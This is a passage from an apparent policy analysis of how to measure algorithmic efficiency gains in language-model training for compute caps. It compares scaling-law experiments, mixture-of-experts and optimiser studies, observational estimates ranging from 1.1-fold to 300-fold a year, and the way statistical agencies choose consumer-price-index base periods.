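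Part of the shortfall may come from how the gains were measured, though. The 1.33 figure is the distance between two fitted scaling curves, whereas the component gains come from individual training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs of the complete recipes, they found a gain of 2.7, much closer to 3.55. For these four parts, an index that combined published component gains would overstate progress by 30% to 170%. Comparing complete recipes avoids this problem, but the regulator still has to choose between fitted curves and individual runs, and that choice alone changes the gain by a factor of two.

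### One budget, two ways to spend it

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from replacing the 2020 scaling rule, known as Kaplan scaling, with the Chinchilla rule. They assumed that the loss formula from the Chinchilla work was correct, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and calculated the loss that each rule would produce, without training any models.

The formulas show why the gain is small in small runs but grows with compute. At 10^18 FLOP, Kaplan scaling uses about 50 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens. Chinchilla scaling uses 80 million parameters and 2.1 billion tokens, which gives nearly the same loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan scaling uses 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter, while Chinchilla scaling uses 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. This difference produces the 3.7-fold gain given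 earlier for this budget. By the same formula, the gain reaches about 18-fold at 10^24 FLOP.

These figures assume that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly and that the Chinchilla formula holds at every size. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to using small models, leaving the vocabulary out of the parameter count, and fixing the length of the warm-up period at the start of training. Anyone who derives a reference curve from small runs risks similar errors.

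### Growth of 63% a year, or none

The most important result for an index, described in the previous section, is that a mixture-of-experts transformer trained on growing budgets but otherwise unchanged appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a dense transformer. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token.

Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformer gains 63% a year on the LSTM, using an estimate that the compute of frontier models grows 4.2-fold a year. Recalculating with the exponents in the current version of the paper gives 75% if the transformer's budget grows at that rate, and 49% if the LSTM's budget does.

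*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, applies this reasoning to the whole period since 2018. Its author, who disclaims expertise in the subject, guesses that, apart from the transformer and the change of scaling rule, better architectures and optimisers have improved training efficiency less than tenfold.

The zero in the comparison with a dense transformer has weaker support. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts models but trained none to test this. In such a model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store many more parameters without doing more computation per token. Because the method is hard to test in small models, they relied on earlier studies, most of which found a gain of 2 or less.

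Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, show that small tests of mixtures of experts can be misleading. They trained over 2,000 models and compared mixtures of experts with dense models that used the same computation per token. With 10 or 20 million active parameters, the mixtures never beat the dense models. With 50 million or more, even poorly configured mixtures often did. When Li and colleagues gave the 10-million-parameter models 20 times as much text and the 20-million-parameter models five times as much, the results resembled those at 50 million, so the deciding factor seems to be training compute rather than model size. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million parameters, so they might have found no gain if they had tested mixtures of experts at that size.

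The two papers that Forethought cites for a growing gain used larger models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, tuning the dense and mixture-of-experts models separately. The gain rose with compute in every configuration they tested, up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They predicted a gain of over 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

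In that test, the dense model received about 164 tokens per parameter, roughly eight times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. A larger dense model trained on less text might have used the same compute better, which would have made the gain smaller. The ratio of 7 therefore applies to a dense reference with the same data budget as the new model, and could differ for one that splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens.

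*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) gives higher estimates, with a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a gain of more than 40-fold beyond 10^25. These estimates come from a formula fitted to over 100 runs. The largest models had 3.7 billion parameters in total, and the longest runs used 130 billion tokens. Training the largest model on that many tokens would have taken less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP even if every parameter had been active, so the estimate at 10^25 extends the formula to more than 3,000 times the compute of any run it was fitted to.

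Krajewski and colleagues also explain why a well-known 2022 study reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of mixtures disappears in large models. That study used the same 130 billion training tokens for models of every size. This was too little text for the large models, and the shortage hurt mixtures more because they need longer training to become competitive. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the amount of text with model size, the advantage grew too. The scaling rule can therefore determine both how large a gain is and whether it rises or falls with compute.

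Theory does not settle whether the gain from extra experts changes with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law and leave its exponents alone. Under those conditions the gain would stay roughly constant, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

The table shows how much a growing gain would change their comparison. It combines compute growth of 4.2-fold a year and the current exponents for the LSTM and the transformer with two rates of growth in the gain. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted implies that the gain rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, while the two figures from Krajewski and colleagues imply about 15%.

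| Gain from mixture of experts | Yearly growth against a dense transformer | Yearly growth against an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, as Gundlach and colleagues assume | 0% | 75% |
| Rising as in Krajewski and colleagues | 9% | 97% |
| Rising as in Tian and colleagues | 16% | 113% |

The gain from mixture of experts probably does grow, rather than having zero growth as assumed here, but that growth would raise both columns. For models whose training method never changes, the rate would still be many times higher with the LSTM as the reference than with the dense transformer.

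### Data as part of the recipe

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on one dataset, so their experiments cannot show how much of an index's growth comes from better text. In an experiment published in September 2026, Patel and Han also varied the data, representing each year with one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. All runs used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

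At the largest budget, Patel and Han measured gains of 12-fold for data and 3.7-fold for models, or 51% and 24% a year. When they directly compared the 2025 model recipe on 2025 data with the 2019 pair, efficiency had grown 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, with an error range reaching about 20-fold. The combined gain is well below the 44-fold product of the separate gains, as it was for the components of the transformer.

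This fits poorly with their conclusion that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. They base that conclusion on benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, where adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation. Effects can add in scores without multiplying in compute, because scores do not have to rise by the same amount with each doubling of compute. An index that tracked data and model progress separately and multiplied the results would have overstated the total gain almost threefold.

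A later base year can also give a weaker reference. The Pile, a later and more varied dataset than OpenWebText, did much worse on these benchmarks. Patel and Han attribute this to the mismatch between English multiple-choice questions and a dataset full of scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and code. A regulator that used the Pile as its base would measure a larger gain from later data than one that used OpenWebText. At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX model's recipe also did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe, although it reached a lower loss on one collection of educational text.

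OpenWebText has a different problem as a reference because it contains only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 450-million-parameter model, using about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Larger runs would have to repeat the text, so the reference curve would depend on a rule for repetition that nobody needed in 2019. This would happen at budgets far below those that a cap would address.

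These data gains may also shrink in larger models, which Patel and Han think can benefit from text that would only hinder small ones. Their benchmark favours the kind of text that recent filters select, and they mainly tuned the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. A reference recipe should specify its data, but the ratio of 12 to 3.7 should not be applied to large runs.

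### How well the reference is tuned

The LSTM experiments show how much tuning can matter. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not memorise its data. The LSTM recipes of 2017 used it because their datasets were small, but it hurts performance when web text is plentiful. Gundlach and colleagues trained a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM with and without the recommended dropout, tuning the learning rate in both cases. The loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without.

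That difference looks minor, but the LSTM's curve is so flat that closing it takes a great deal of compute. After subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.9, the two values are 4.6 and 4.0, and

(4.6 / 4.0)^(1/0.067) ≈ 8

Dropout hurts this model about as much as an eightfold cut in its training compute. If Gundlach and colleagues had kept the dropout setting used in 2017, the transformer's measured gain at small scale might have been closer to 60 than to 7.9. Removing dropout makes the comparison fairer to the architecture, but it also makes the reference a recipe that people did not use in 2017.

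They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap further or even change the LSTM's slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. Better settings have changed such a comparison before. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), which supplied their LSTM settings, used an automated search to find good settings, and ordinary LSTMs then outperformed newer architectures that had supposedly surpassed them.

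Poorly tuned baselines have also inflated the reported gains from new optimisers. Many papers claim that a new optimiser trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted each optimiser's settings until no further change helped. Many earlier papers had used a baseline derived from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only its learning rate could make a 100-million-parameter model train twice as fast. The best alternatives trained models at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and only 1.1 times as fast for the largest models.

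Comparing optimisers at the same settings is also unfair, because their best settings can differ. The Lion optimiser works best with a weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Comparing models halfway through training to save compute is unreliable too, because the ranking may reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end.

Tuning can even change whether a gain seems to depend on scale, so the decline from 1.4 to 1.1 may not be a property of the new optimisers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) adjusted the settings by a rule as the models grew, and the speedup stayed at about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed how Muon, one of the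 optimisers, controls the size of the parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, its speedup rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and it grew with longer training. An index official who saw only one of these studies could reasonably have classed the gain as shrinking, constant or growing, depending on the study.

### Writing down a reference recipe

Besides the training details from the AlexNet example, a language-model recipe would need a frozen copy of the training text and tokenizer, a rule for when to repeat text, and a formula for choosing the model size and number of tokens at each compute budget. A mixture-of-experts recipe would also have to specify the number and size of the experts, since Li and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they added experts.

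An index needs separate rules for tuning, because otherwise the party that tunes more will appear to have the better method. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists what must be tuned for a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate and its warm-up and decay, the momentum settings, weight decay, gradient clipping, batch size and numerical precision. It recommends giving each optimiser a comparable tuning budget. An index should therefore state how many trial runs each recipe receives, at what sizes, and how settings carry over to runs too large to tune.

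The definition must also specify which operations count. Patel and Han left the vocabulary out of their parameter count, and Tian and colleagues excluded its operations from compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured their models' operations with a profiler. The difference may be small in a billion-parameter model, but it would greatly change the results for an LSTM that is 94% vocabulary. Wen and colleagues measured speedups in tokens, because a good implementation of the new optimisers adds less than 10% overhead to each step. When the speedup is only 1.1×, that overhead could cancel most of it.

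A count of operations also leaves out memory and training time. Extra experts lower the loss at the same number of operations per token, but they take up memory that a FLOP budget doesn't include, as *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) points out. A developer with plenty of memory can thus obtain a larger measured gain than one without. By contrast, software that shortens a training run without changing the number of operations does not register as a gain.

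By these standards, the four obvious candidates for a reference differ considerably.

| Candidate | What it offers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2017-style transformer | A slope close to that of modern transformers, with a gap of only 1.33 at a loss of 5.3 | The tested version mixes old and new parts, and its early form of normalisation is less stable |
| Chinchilla-style recipe | An explicit scaling rule and a published formula for loss | The formula belongs to its own data and tokenizer |
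| Recent open recipe | Public code, data and training records, with careful tuning | Its largest runs are still well below frontier size |
| Unpublished 2023 frontier setup | Experience with very large runs | Nobody outside the company could rerun or check it |

The Chinchilla formula is tempting because a regulator could calculate the reference compute for any loss without training a model:

C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

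But this curve has a slope of 0.154, compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer of Gundlach and colleagues, who used different data and a different tokenizer. If a regulator took the published formula as its reference and measured new recipes on Gundlach's set-up, the gain would appear to fall by about 60% with each tenfold increase in compute, because the two curves are not comparable. A second team that refitted the original Chinchilla data also estimated an irreducible loss of 1.8 instead of 1.69. The scaling rule works well as part of a reference recipe, but the regulator would have to train models with it on the index's own text.

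An unpublished frontier recipe from 2023 might match the behaviour of very large runs better than any public recipe, but outsiders could not verify its curve. They could extend it to a new test set only if the company had kept the data and software and was willing to run them again.

A recent open recipe is the best of the four for a recalibrated cap. It could resemble the one in the optimiser study by Wen, Hall and colleagues, which combines a standard transformer with public datasets. They released their code, the best settings they found and the records of their runs. They trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on up to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about four orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run of Gundlach and colleagues, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still require extrapolating by almost three more.

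Even after the recipe is published, someone could find a learning rate that makes it twice as efficient, which would halve every newer recipe's gain over it. The definition would therefore have to specify whether the reference is the recipe as originally run or the best version anyone can find. If the original recipe was well tuned, it is the safer choice for a legal standard because it stays fixed.

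## Estimates from historical models: how the base year changes the measured rate

Studies of released models mostly estimate that training efficiency improves between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Much of that spread comes from the choice of starting point. These studies cover far larger training runs than the controlled experiments, but they rarely hold a reference recipe fixed. Instead, they usually measure from the first model to reach some score or from the average model of some early period.

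### Two ways to measure past progress

The simpler method follows one level of performance over time. Suppose the first model to score 50 on a test was trained with 10^24 FLOP in January 2023, and a year later another developer reached the same score with 10^23 FLOP. By this measure, efficiency rose tenfold in a year. But if the first developer wasted compute and could have reached 50 with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, better methods account for only a threefold gain.

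The other method fits an equation to many models at once. In its simplest form,

capability = k × ln C + b × t

where C is training compute and t is time in years. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures how much it rises each year at constant compute. The yearly efficiency gain is then e^(b/k). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after they have accounted for labour and capital. The remainder includes everything that improved over time, including better data and any compute the researchers failed to count.

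The effects of compute and time are hard to separate because compute has grown over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If every developer had followed that trend exactly, ln C would rise by 1.61 a year, and we could estimate only the sum 1.61k + b from the data. A large k with a small b would fit as well as a small k with a large b. In practice, developers deviate from the trend, and the separate estimates of k and b depend on those deviations.

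### Eight months, compounded

The usual starting point is the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, whose equations for effective parameters and data appear in the first section. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank, an older standard test set. They compared about 90 versions of their equation by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

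This uncertainty matters more the further back the base year is. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolate their results to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, using a slightly faster rate pooled from their ten best versions. A doubling time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400 over nine years, and the ends of its 95% interval would give 190 and 17 million. They warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data, because early researchers did not train their models on such large amounts of compute.

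They also tested whether the rate changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017. An index that began in 2012 would therefore average a slower early period with a faster later one, though the data are too sparse to show this reliably. When they dropped the transformers, about half the sample, the central estimate was still 8.8 months, but the result was too noisy to rule out zero progress.

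In these estimates, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer lowers loss by 4.6%, which they convert into a 7.2-fold compute gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). A change in how researchers split or score the test text could look like a gain of the same size if it lowered measured loss by 4.6%. The estimated gain is nearly the same at 10^22 FLOP (6.6-fold) because their equation gives transformers and older networks the same scaling exponents. Their method therefore could not have detected the strong dependence on scale that the controlled experiments found.

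### Developers choose how much to spend

The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is false and can bias the result. Developers probably test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a run to pay for. Compute is then correlated with the unobserved quality of the methods, and the regression attributes the effects of one to the other.

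The bias could make the regression either underestimate or overestimate progress. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if developers with better methods use less data because they need less to beat their competitors. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. Over five years, these rates would lower a cap by factors of 2.3 and 105, compared with a correct factor of 9.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume.

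Some evidence suggests that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. They estimate that the exponent relating loss to data is about 0.04, but in experiments with a fixed method it is about 0.37. The rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so by Whitfill's first-pass calculation, their estimate of the rate is about nine times too high.

That factor divides the growth rate in the exponent, not the 2.7-fold yearly gain itself. If it held for the whole estimate, the yearly gain would fall from 2.7-fold to about 1.12-fold, and compute requirements would halve about every six years. Nine years of progress would produce a 2.7-fold gain instead of a 7,400-fold one. That is a very large correction to base on one comparison of exponents. Whitfill notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the original study attributes the gap to the scale of the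 models in its data.

Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated a separate efficiency level for each major developer. It used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small ones. Even within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

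After removing these differences, they found that shared progress between the first and last of three periods was worth 7.5 times as much compute. Their published coefficients also allow a change of base. If the transformed test score is δ higher in a given period than in the first, and a tenfold increase in compute raises it by β, the progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Subtracting the second period's δ from the third's, and using the result in place of δ, gives the gain since the second period instead of the first.

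| Models | Gain by 2024–25 from a 2022–23 base | Gain by 2024–25 from a 2023–24 base |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 7.5 | 0.97 |
| Major developers, 122 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Major developers, smaller half | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Major developers, larger half | 51 | 1.3 |

For the full sample, moving the base forward by less than a year removes the whole gain. Larger models from major developers show a 51-fold gain from the early base and almost none from the later one. Many of these coefficients have large standard errors, especially for the smaller models, so the table is weak evidence that progress stopped. But it does show that converting 7.5 into a yearly rate and applying it to a later base would be unsafe.

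Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest training run that reached a fixed score of 15%, corrected for guessing. Among major developers, that run shrank 50-fold. When small developers were included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold. The test, threshold and starting year were the same, so the 160-fold difference comes entirely from which developers are included.

### One dataset and three reference families

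*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed training recipes as a reference. It combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. To estimate k, the effect of compute, it uses families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Three families had enough data for the estimate, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each.

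The choice of family changes the answer fivefold, and a short calculation shows why. On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. To keep up, a family with slope k would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.55/k) every year. Developers actually multiplied theirs by about five, so the efficiency gain is roughly

G = e^(0.55/k) / 5

| Reference family | k | Yearly compute growth it would need | Gain by this formula | Published gain (95% interval) |
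|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21-fold | 4.2 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16-fold | 3.1 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98-fold | 20 | 20 (7 to 50) |

Because k is in the exponent, a family that benefits little from extra compute makes later progress look very fast. If these rates lasted for three years, a cap based on LLaMA 2 would fall 64-fold and one based on LLaMA 3.1 would fall 8,000-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their headline figure of sixfold a year uses the average slope of the three families.

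They also tried the simpler method of following bands of capability over time, and found yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Neighbouring bands could give very different results. Models that scored from 1.3 to 1.6 showed a 300-fold yearly gain, while those that scored from 1.4 to 1.7 showed a tenfold gain. The 0.1 shift between these bands is smaller than the 0.17 difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same scale.

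These data could in principle show whether the gain depends on scale, but there were too few frontier models of sufficiently different sizes to test it. The published rates were calculated assuming that the gain does not depend on scale.

### The estimate of 60× a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest prominent estimate. Scher distinguishes "catch-up" progress (the fall in compute needed to match an existing capability) from progress in what the best developers could achieve with a given budget. A cap at a fixed capability depends on catch-up progress.

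Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 points and so on), he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those. On a weighted average of the lines for nine thresholds, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. The median across twelve thresholds is 16-fold. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

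The published slopes and weights are enough to recalculate the average by starting date:

| Score thresholds | First model on the line | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | March 2023 | 15 |
| 25 to 40 | July 2024 to January 2025 | 37 |
| 45 | February 2025 | 30,000 |
| All nine | | 57 |

Later start dates go with both faster progress and higher scores, so these figures don't show whether the date or the score accounts for the faster progress. When Scher reran the whole analysis using only models from July 2024 onwards, the weighted average rose to 71-fold, while the median barely changed, at 17-fold.

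GPT-4 was the first model in the data to pass the lowest thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because Scher had no usable compute figures for earlier, weaker models. GPT-4 scored 21.5, far above 5, so using its compute as the starting point for the 5-point threshold probably exaggerates the progress that followed.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark study above, objected to the other end of the table, arguing that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The developers of these two models are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so anyone who matches the models later will seem to have made enormous progress. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models like these and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini. He also thought the method was unreliable because its results ranged from 1.15-fold to more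 than 19,000-fold a year.

Scher replied by removing both models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, but noted that the fall was still considerable given that Grok 3 alone probably caused it. He also agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

The 45-point threshold remains unstable even without Grok 3. Its line still implies a rate of more than 3,000-fold a year, based on a handful of models released within seven months. Leaving out this threshold reduces the weighted average from 60-fold a year to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary of these data.

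Grok 4 shows how badly a single starting model can distort a short series. Scher excluded it from the main analysis because its compute estimate was too uncertain. Including it raises the gain on the line for 50 points from 2.1-fold a year to 2.65 × 10^16-fold, because extending a large apparent saving within weeks to a full year compounds it many times. These lines had no weight in the average of 57.

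### From 1.1× to 300×

Anson Ho, the first author of two of these studies, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Across the studies of pre-training, the error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The interval for his own 2024 study was revised from 1.8–6.3 to 1.5–64. His best guess for all of training, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He said this guess might change from day to day.

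Ho also gave a reason to doubt his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer recipe nearly a million times as efficient, even though the two architectures are fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference. However, he found a gain of two- to fivefold a year when he compared GPT-3 with a recent OpenAI model that took about the same compute and scored much higher on a knowledge test.

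Policy documents cite different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments would have to keep lowering compute thresholds, gives 3- to 60-fold a year. Current forecasts, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still use the 8.4-month halving time. Over three years, a threshold lowered to keep pace would fall 8-fold at the lowest of these rates and 216,000-fold at the highest.

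### A cap needs the latest model, not the first

For a cap at a fixed capability, much of this disagreement has no effect on the current limit. If the first model to reach the target was inefficient, K and the measured gain both rise by the same factor, so the choice of first model cancels out, as the reference recipe does in a cap at a fixed loss. The cap then equals the compute used by the most efficient model to reach the target so far.

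In an extreme example from Scher's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 65.9 points in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the least of any model in the data that scored above 65. If the line for 65 points starts with Grok 4, efficiency appears to improve by a factor of two billion a year. If Grok 4 is left out, DeepSeek's model is the only one on the line, so no rate can be calculated. Either way, a regulator that wanted to keep developers below 65 points would have had to set the compute limit under 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

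The rate matters again when the cap has to last until the next review. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 points with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23. If the required compute fell threefold a year, the figure would be 1.3 × 10^24. A regulator that relied on the threefold rate would set next year's cap four to seven times as high as these predictions imply. Frequent reviews would reduce this error more reliably than a better choice of base year.

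Even the current figure is only an upper limit on the compute that the best methods need. Many companies do not disclose their training compute, and an unpublished method may already use less. Some efficient models also learned from the outputs of larger ones, and the usual compute figures leave out the compute used to train those larger models. Scher counts this as real catch-up progress, which makes sense if the larger models remain available, but a recipe that has to work without them should not be credited with the same saving.

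The measured rate also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used several thousand models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with errors below 2%, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A regulator that used one of the four stable benchmarks might see little reason to lower its cap. However, a benchmark would also look stable if most models scored near its maximum.

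Historical records are least useful for estimating how much compute an old recipe would need today, because nobody ran the old recipes at current sizes. Model families like LLaMA come closest to a fixed recipe, but the three families had only four data points each, and their slopes differed enough to change the estimated yearly gain from fourfold to twentyfold. A regulator that wants to use such a family as its reference would have to train more models with the same recipe, at sizes closer to the cap.

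## How statistical agencies choose and replace base periods

Statistical agencies regularly replace part of the base of a consumer price index, some of them every year, without causing a jump in the published figures. A regulator could use much of their procedure to recalibrate a cap. But agencies update an index to follow what people buy, whereas a cap has to stay at one level of capability. Agencies also have records of old prices, while a regulator would have to train a model again with an old recipe or extrapolate the recipe's results from smaller runs.

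### Three periods in one base

The "base period" of a price index can mean three different things. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a guide for compilers of consumer price indices (CPIs), defines each separately. The index reference period is the period in which the index equals 100. The price reference period is the one whose prices the agency compares with current prices. The weight reference period is the one whose spending data determine how much each product counts.

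The weight, price and index reference periods often differ. In the current Australian CPI, the weights come from spending in the 2023–24 financial year, while the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses September 2025 as both the price and the index reference period. In one of the IMF's examples, the weight reference period is 2015, the price reference period is December 2017 and the index reference period is 2010.

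Each period has a rough counterpart in an effective-compute index.

| Price index | Effective-compute index | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Index reference period | Base year | The match is close, since both only set the unit |
| Price reference period | Reference recipe | A product has one recorded average price, but a recipe needs a different amount of compute for every loss |
| Weight reference period | Reference scale | Shoppers determine the weights, but a regulator chooses the loss that its cap enforces |

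Unlike a price index, which rises when goods become more expensive, the compute-equivalent gain rises when a given loss takes less compute to reach.

Official bodies use the word "rebasing" in different ways. Statistics Canada and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) use it to mean changing the index reference period, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) calls re-referencing. The IMF uses it to mean introducing new products and weights. A law that said what should happen "if the index is rebased" would therefore need to define the word.

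### Choosing a base period

The IMF prefers a whole year to a single month as the price reference period for an index that rarely gets new weights. In a single month, some seasonal products are unavailable or unusually expensive, so the agency has to estimate their prices. An unusual starting month can also mislead readers at first about how much prices have changed. Agencies that update their weights every year often use a single month.

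Despite this preference for typical prices, agencies do not wait for a normal year to update the weights. Statistics Canada's *An Analysis of the 2026 Consumer Price Index Basket Update* (2026) shows that air transport made up 1.14% of the basket based on 2017 spending, 0.26% of the 2020 basket and 1.15% of the 2025 basket. The agency used weights from 2020, a pandemic year, and then replaced them with weights from 2021. An unusual reference recipe could do more harm if a regulator kept it for a decade. In the historical estimates, for example, the LLaMA 3.1 family implied an efficiency gain of 20-fold a year, compared with fourfold for LLaMA 2.

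Agencies also want reliable data. People tend to underreport alcohol and tobacco in household surveys, so Statistics Canada compares their answers with retail sales and tax records. It also compares changes in the quantities people buy with changes in prices to judge whether new weights are plausible, according to its *Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper*. For the 2026 update, it chose the best spending data available in time.

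Agencies want recent weights, but better data take time to collect. In the IMF's illustration, an agency surveys households in 2015, processes the results in 2016, collects prices for the new basket throughout 2017 and starts the new index in January 2018. The IMF recommends new weights at least every five years. Statistics Canada used to update its weights every four or five years, moved to every two years with its 2011 basket, and now updates them annually. Its weights based on 2025 spending entered the index for May 2026.

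Agencies change the index reference period much less often. The ABS kept 2011–12 until October 2025 because a change inconveniences people whose contracts use the index and can lose some historical detail. Sometimes a change is necessary for precision. The Australian index for audio, visual and computing equipment falls as technology improves, and if it falls far enough, rounding to two decimal places hides small price changes.

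Most agencies introduce a new index reference period together with a new price reference period. The IMF notes that unfamiliar index numbers make users aware of the new basket, and that users may miss the change if the old reference period stays. A regulator that replaced the reference recipe but kept the old unit would therefore have to announce the replacement clearly.

### New units and new weights

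A small example shows why the two kinds of change need different rules. Suppose people buy only bread and eggs. In year 1 they buy 50 loaves and 25 boxes of eggs. By year 2 bread has become more expensive, and they buy 30 loaves and 45 boxes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $2 | $4 | $6 |
| Price of a box of eggs | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Cost of the year 1 basket | $200 | $300 | $400 |
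| Index, year 1 = 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Same index, year 2 = 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 133.3 |
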